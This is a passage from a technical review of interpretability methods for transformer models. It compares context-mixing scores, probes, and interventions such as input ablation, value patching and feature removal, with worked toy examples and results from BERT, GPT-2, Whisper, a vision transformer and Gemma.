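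*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes sinks whose value vectors have almost zero length. Norm-based scores discount these sinks, as they do BERT's separators. A sink with long value vectors would still score highly under both norms and Value Zeroing, unless Value Zeroing replaced the sink's value vector with the average for the same token in other texts instead of with zeros. For Llama's marker, that average is the vector itself, so the score would be zero.

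Brunner and colleagues studied sinks in BERT by analyzing the attention weights. A BERT head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, each with 64 coordinates. They proved that for any text longer than 65 tokens, infinitely many other sets of positive weights that sum to one would give the same result. They therefore subtracted the component of the weights that cancels out in the sum and called the remainder effective attention.

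In the toy layer, effective attention lowers the separator's weight from 0.7 to about 0.02, leaves the cue's at about 0.20 and raises the target's from 0.10 to about 0.17. The weighted sum is still (0.17, 0.40). In BERT, the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappears. But effective attention doesn't show what each token contributed. The toy target's weight rises because its value vector points the same way as the separator's, so the method moves most of the separator's contribution to the target.

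### Scores based on the spread of attention

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues introduced the mixing score based on the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over all tokens. In most of the models they studied, it falls from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, when attention sinks form.

The entropy doesn't measure what a token receives. If we swap the toy layer's weights so that the cue gets 0.7 and the separator 0.2, the entropy stays the same, but the cue's contribution grows from 0.40 to 1.40. Conversely, the result about BERT's attention weights shows that in a long text the entropy could change while the head's output stayed exactly the same. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a head that attends to a sink from one that attends to the previous token.

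Averaging raw entropies also causes a problem with text length. In a left-to-right model, the token at position $i$ has only $i$ tokens to attend to, so its entropy can be at most $\log i$. Perfectly even attention would give an average of 0.79 in a text of 4 tokens and 3.64 in a text of 100. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* corrects for this by dividing each entropy by its maximum:

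$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{-\sum_{j \leq i} \alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}}{\log i}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The sum leaves out the first token, which can attend only to itself. Uniform attention now scores 1 in a text of any length, but the corrected score still depends only on the attention weights.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared these patterns with task performance. Linear probes trained on multiple-choice questions and sentence classification did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the models, where most attention went to sinks. When the researchers applied the model's own output layer to intermediate representations, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed roughly flat until 40–60% of the way through and then rose, at least in the larger models. Probes therefore did not do best at the layers with the broadest attention. Early mixing may still have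 helped, because the later representations contain what it brought in.

The paper's explanation is that the middle layers compress representations, which makes the relevant features easier for a linear probe to read. It measures compression on the matrix that contains all the tokens' vectors. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The squared length of the whole matrix along its main direction is at least as large as along the first token's direction, which gives

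$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. If the first vector has length 100 and 99 others have length 1, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length.

The researchers supported this link with an intervention in LLaMA3 8B. They removed the output of the first layer's feed-forward network at the first position, which prevented the very long vector from forming. The entropy of the matrix stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In some other models, sinks persisted even after the compression disappeared.

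This is good evidence that one long vector causes the measured compression, but weaker evidence that compression helps probes. Making the first token's vector 100 times longer compresses the matrix by this measure, but if every other vector stays the same, a probe for grammatical number at the verb's position would perform as well as before. The looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, also provide some evidence against the idea that compression helps probes. They don't show consistent compression, yet linear probes still tended to do best in their middle layers.

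## Whether the model uses what is mixed in or encoded

Suppose the toy layer feeds a final step that chooses between *were* and *was* from the first coordinate alone. The layer's output is (1.17, 0.40) for a plural subject and (1.17, −0.40) for a singular one. Value Zeroing attributes 99% of the mixing to the cue, and a linear probe recovers the subject's grammatical number perfectly, but the model picks the same verb for both sentences.

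If the final step computes a weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, the difference between a plural and a singular subject changes the result by $0.80\,w_2$. Neither method's result depends on $w_2$, because Value Zeroing measures nothing past the layer's output and the probe learns its own weights from the labels. Their agreement supports the claim that the layer brought information about grammatical number to the target, but both may describe information that no later layer uses.

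BERT nearly always predicts the right word, so it must use the subject's number somewhere. Whether it uses the copy at a particular layer and position is still an open question.

### Plausible and faithful scores

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* distinguishes plausible scores, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. Cue alignment tests plausibility because it measures how well a score picks out the word a linguist would choose. If BERT had picked *were* without relying on *pictures*, a high score for *pictures* would be plausible but unfaithful.

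Testing faithfulness means changing something and measuring the model's output. Researchers have used three main interventions:

- **Input ablation** blanks out a word in the text and runs the whole model again.
- **Activation patching** overwrites an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another run, then lets the rest of the model continue.
- **Removal of a probed property** deletes from a representation whatever a probe can use to predict the property.

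For a linear probe that reads number along a direction $u$ of length 1, the removal is

$$r' = r - (r \cdot u)\,u$$

In the toy layer, $u$ is (0, 1), and both outputs become (1.17, 0). Real representations usually encode number in several directions, so researchers train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) credit amnesic probing with showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much a task depends on the property. Lasri and colleagues used the same approach to erase number in BERT.

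Tiwari and colleagues also cite later work arguing that a removal should be complete and selective. A linear removal is incomplete if the model stores number in the XOR code, because a linear probe finds no direction to delete and later layers can still decode number. The removal is unselective if the deleted direction carries other information the model needs.

### Blanking out words in BERT

The BERT study tested faithfulness by input ablation. For each token $i$, the researchers replaced the token with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell:

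$$b_i = p(y \mid e) - p(y \mid e \setminus e_i)$$

Here $e$ is the input, and $p$ compares only the right and wrong words, such as *were* and *was*. They combined each context-mixing score across layers using rollout, then computed the rank correlation between the result and $b$.

| Score, combined by rollout | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
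| Norms of weighted value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with the residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Norms with the residual and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of all the methods, including the gradient scores. In the running example, blanking out *pictures* lowered fine-tuned BERT's probability for *were* by 0.99, and Value Zeroing also ranked *pictures* first. The gradient scores tended to highlight *hat*, and the attention-based scores tended to highlight the marker at the start of the text.

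Correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 look modest, but the measure itself may be part of the reason. In these sentences one word usually decides the answer, so the blank-out scores of the other tokens may be close to zero and in nearly arbitrary order. A rank correlation counts that order as much as it counts the cue. If two scores both rank the cue first among $n$ tokens and order the rest independently, their expected correlation within the sentence is

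$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

For ten tokens this is 0.27, so a score that found the cue every time might do no better than Value Zeroing did. A score that ranked the cue last of the ten but put the other nine in the right order would get a higher value, 0.45. Counting how often a score and the blank-out test agree on the most important word would be more informative.

The two sides of the comparison also differ in that blanking out a word changes the attention weights, while Value Zeroing holds them fixed. Letting the weights change is right for a test of what the whole model depends on, but even a perfectly accurate Value Zeroing score would miss the part of the effect that comes from those changes, and rollout adds its own errors.

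Whether GlobEnc counts as faithful depends on the test. In Modarressi and colleagues' sentiment experiments, its scores agreed well with gradients, but here their correlation with blank-out scores is close to zero. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show which test is at fault. The BERT study argues against using gradients as the standard, because different gradient methods disagree considerably.

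None of these correlations is for a single layer. Blanking out *pictures* shows that BERT's output depends on the word, but it can't show whether the output depends on what layer 9 mixes in from that word.

### Silencing cues in speech

Mohebbi and colleagues ran a similar test on their French recordings. When they silenced the part of the recording that contained the cue, such as *les*, the XLSR models' confidence in the correct spelling of the target fell significantly.

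Whisper has two versions of the cue, one in the audio and one in the text its decoder has already generated. Silencing the audio cue did not significantly affect Whisper's confidence, but replacing the text cue with an unknown token significantly reduced it. Removing both cues led to the same drop.

These results match the cue-contribution scores, which were high in the middle layers of XLSR and in Whisper's decoder. They are also an example of information that is mixed in and decodable but has little effect on the output. The jump in probe accuracy at layer 20 of Whisper-medium's encoder, where cue contribution was also slightly raised, suggests that the encoder brought some information about number from the cue to the target. Silencing the cue, which removes that information at its source, left Whisper about as confident as before.

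The study averaged the confidence results over the models in each family, so the averages may not describe Whisper-medium exactly. The control condition silenced the target word, which should reduce confidence in any model. A second control that blanked out an unrelated written word would have been useful, because an unknown token in the decoder's text might lower the decoder's confidence whatever word it replaced.

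### Patching one cue among several

Input ablation can't show at which layer a cue matters. Amirzadeh and colleagues came closer to this with value patching, which they compared with Value Zeroing on the biographies with two to six gender cues. For each text that the model completed with the right pronoun, they did the following:

1. They wrote a second version with every cue changed to the opposite gender, so that *actor* became *actress* and *he* became *she*. A fixed name of the opposite gender replaced the first name, and a fixed surname replaced the surname.
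2. They ran the model on this version and saved the value vectors.
3. They ran the model on the original text, but overwrote one token's value vector at one layer with the saved one.
4. They subtracted the new probability of the correct pronoun from the original probability.

Value patching, like Value Zeroing, leaves the attention weights at the chosen layer unchanged. Value Zeroing removes everything that *actor* supplies, including the profession, and measures the change in the target's representation, whereas value patching replaces the value vector of *actor* with that of *actress*, which keeps most of the information about the profession, and measures the change in the prediction.

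The two methods mostly agreed. In fine-tuned BERT, the first cue had the largest effect on the prediction and also the highest Value Zeroing score. In GPT-2, both methods ranked the later cues higher. This agreement is better evidence about what the model uses than agreement with a probe would be, because one of the two methods measures the output. But the methods aren't fully independent. Both act through value vectors, so both would miss a cue that mattered mainly because its key changed the attention weights.

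When a text had only two cues, the first name and the surname, patching the first name affected GPT-2's prediction more. Amirzadeh and colleagues find this reasonable, because a surname does not indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. They say that in GPT-2 the first cue generally contributes least according to Value Zeroing, and they mention no exception for two cues. If that also holds for these texts, Value Zeroing ranks the surname above the first name, the opposite of the patching result.

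Such a disagreement could arise because GPT-2 takes in a lot from the surname that has nothing to do with gender, and Value Zeroing would count all of it. The surname's value vector may also contain some gender information that GPT-2 copied from the first name in earlier layers. Patching would detect this information, since in the second version the surname follows a name of the opposite gender.

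The size of the effects matters as much as their order. In fine-tuned BERT, the largest changes in probability were roughly 0.15 with two cues, 0.015 with four and less than 0.01 with six. The paper says that cues contributing more to the representation "also play a crucial role in the model's final decision". That seems too strong for the longer texts, where changing any one cue at any one layer hardly affected the answer.

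Some of this decline could come from measuring the effect in probabilities. Suppose each cue adds 1 to the difference between the model's scores for *his* and *her*, and patching a cue changes its contribution to −1. With two cues, patching one lowers the difference from 2 to 0 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. With six, it lowers the difference from 6 to 4 but the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. Each cue contributes the same amount in both cases, but the measured effect is about 25 times smaller with six cues. Measuring the difference between the scores would avoid this problem.

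GPT-2 chose the right pronoun in 77.9% of the test texts even after fine-tuning, compared with 97.8% for BERT. The analysis excludes errors, so it can't show whether GPT-2 makes them because it relies on different cues.

### Decodable but inert, and the reverse

Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them, and it reached 100% accuracy. In the middle layers, an object's vector affects the predicted count, although a linear probe can barely read the count from it. In the final layers, the probe can read the count from the vector, but the vector barely affects the prediction. Huang and Chang checked this pattern on 20 pairs of images.

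The vectors at object positions in the last layer are inert because a vision transformer of this kind predicts from a summary token, called CLS, and nothing at those positions can reach CLS after the last attention step. Klafka and Ettinger found copies of the subject's grammatical number at other words in BERT's final layer. Those copies are likewise inert when BERT predicts a masked verb, because it uses only the mask's vector. A mixing score computed at one of those words could also be high, in which case both the score and the probe would point to information that the prediction doesn't use.

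A probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping CLS between images changed the model's prediction only when the swap was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the objects to CLS in the middle layers, so later layers would overwrite a count swapped in there. Lasri and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where erasing grammatical number from the masked verb around layer 7 did little harm.

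Conversely, a vector can influence the prediction even when a probe fails to decode the answer from it, and whether this happens depends partly on what the probe looks for. Huang and Chang took a one-object image and, in the early layers, copied a second object's vector into the empty place where that object would have been. The prediction changed from 1 to 2, although a probe for the total did poorly at those layers. An early object vector may contain only the fact that there is an object at that place, which affects the total but isn't enough to determine it.

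Something similar may be true in the middle layers. Huang and Chang acknowledge that patching shows which tokens affect the prediction, but not whether those tokens carry reliable information about the count or some intermediate signal. They also trained their probes on only 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images, and each vector had 768 coordinates. A small signal would be hard to learn from so few examples, even if the next layer could read it easily.

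### Splitting a probe's direction into parts

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction are responsible when removing that direction changes the output. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements true or false, but to answer incorrectly. At layer 20, a direction $w$ separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (0.98 on a measure where 0.5 is chance).

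To split the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 16,384 entries, called features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, then

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 of each ranking had only 22 features in common, though this is more than the 2.4 or so expected by chance. "Shared" features come near the top of both rankings.

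They then removed sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed, and how far the probe's own readout moved.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

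Disturbing the features most aligned with the probe moved its readout three times as far as disturbing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. It was also the larger disturbance, since the probe-aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features.

The paper's title suggests a sharper separation than its results support. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses information along it. The feature set in the first row changed nearly as many, although it was selected using only the probe and the features' activations. That set also moved the probe's readout the most, which doesn't fit the paper's remark that the readout shift runs opposite to behaviour.

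The problem therefore seems to come mainly from ranking features by alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's readout, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature ahead, much as raw attention ranks a separator above a cue because it leaves out the lengths of their value vectors.

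The advantage of shared features over "probe-only" ones, which rank high for the probe but not for the model, was also smaller on new data. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. The study covers one model at one layer and does not compute a context-mixing score.

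### A case of agreement

Findings from probes and interventions sometimes agree. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave text-only problems to models trained on both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, they subtracted the average image-token embedding from the average text-token embedding and removed the resulting direction from the model's vectors.

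In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a grid-navigation task and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. None of 101 random directions matched this effect. A probe that used the same direction did best at the layer where removing it had the most effect.

BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images. For the understanding route, a probe restricted to one such direction was 73% accurate, but removing the direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logical ones. The model may still use this information. Removing a set of 16 directions from the same route lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on logical ones. The model clearly needed something in those directions, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate the spatial part from the rest.

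### When interventions mislead

Defenders of probes can reply that interventions have faults too. Overwriting a vector may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that may be why the output changes. Patching with a vector from a real input reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. When Huang and Chang moved an object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image, they combined vectors that were each normal but would not normally occur together.

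Controls can rule out the simplest kind of damage. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the model still answered only "True" or "False" after every removal, and removing random features had almost no effect. The direction of a change is also informative. Hao and Linzen's flips pushed BERT's accuracy in choosing verbs far below chance, which is hard to explain as damage.

Tiwari and colleagues make a similar argument from their own results, but it is weaker than it looks. When they removed shared features, 90 of the model's answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so it changed 12.1% of its "True" answers and 4.4% of its "False" ones, a clear difference but much less lopsided than 86 to 4.

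An intervention can also miss an effect because it removes the wrong thing. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the text–image direction without putting real images through the model. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layer and strength. When they estimated the direction from real images instead, removing it produced a difference of 33.2 points between the spatial and logical tasks. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4–0.6. At a similarity of 0.5, removing the first direction would leave 87% of the length of a signal along the second.

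Compensation is a deeper problem because it affects the definition of use as well as the experiments. Suppose one head adds 3 to the model's preference for *were*, and a backup head adds 3 only when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing the first head's contribution then changes nothing, so by the definition used here the model doesn't use it, even though the answer on the unmodified sentence came entirely from that head. Holding the backup head's contribution at its normal value of zero during the removal would reveal the full effect of 3. If backup heads are as strong as those Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a test without this precaution could miss most of a component's contribution.

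Because of these problems, finding no effect is weaker evidence than a well-controlled positive result. The exception is when information can no longer reach the output from the position being tested, as with an object's vector after the last layer of the counting model.

When there are only a few possible sources, researchers can look for a backup by removing them together. Mohebbi and colleagues did this for Whisper in the speech study. If the audio cue could stand in for the written one, confidence should have fallen further when both were missing than when only the written cue was. It fell by the same amount in both conditions, so Whisper's encoder does not seem to have held the number as a backup.
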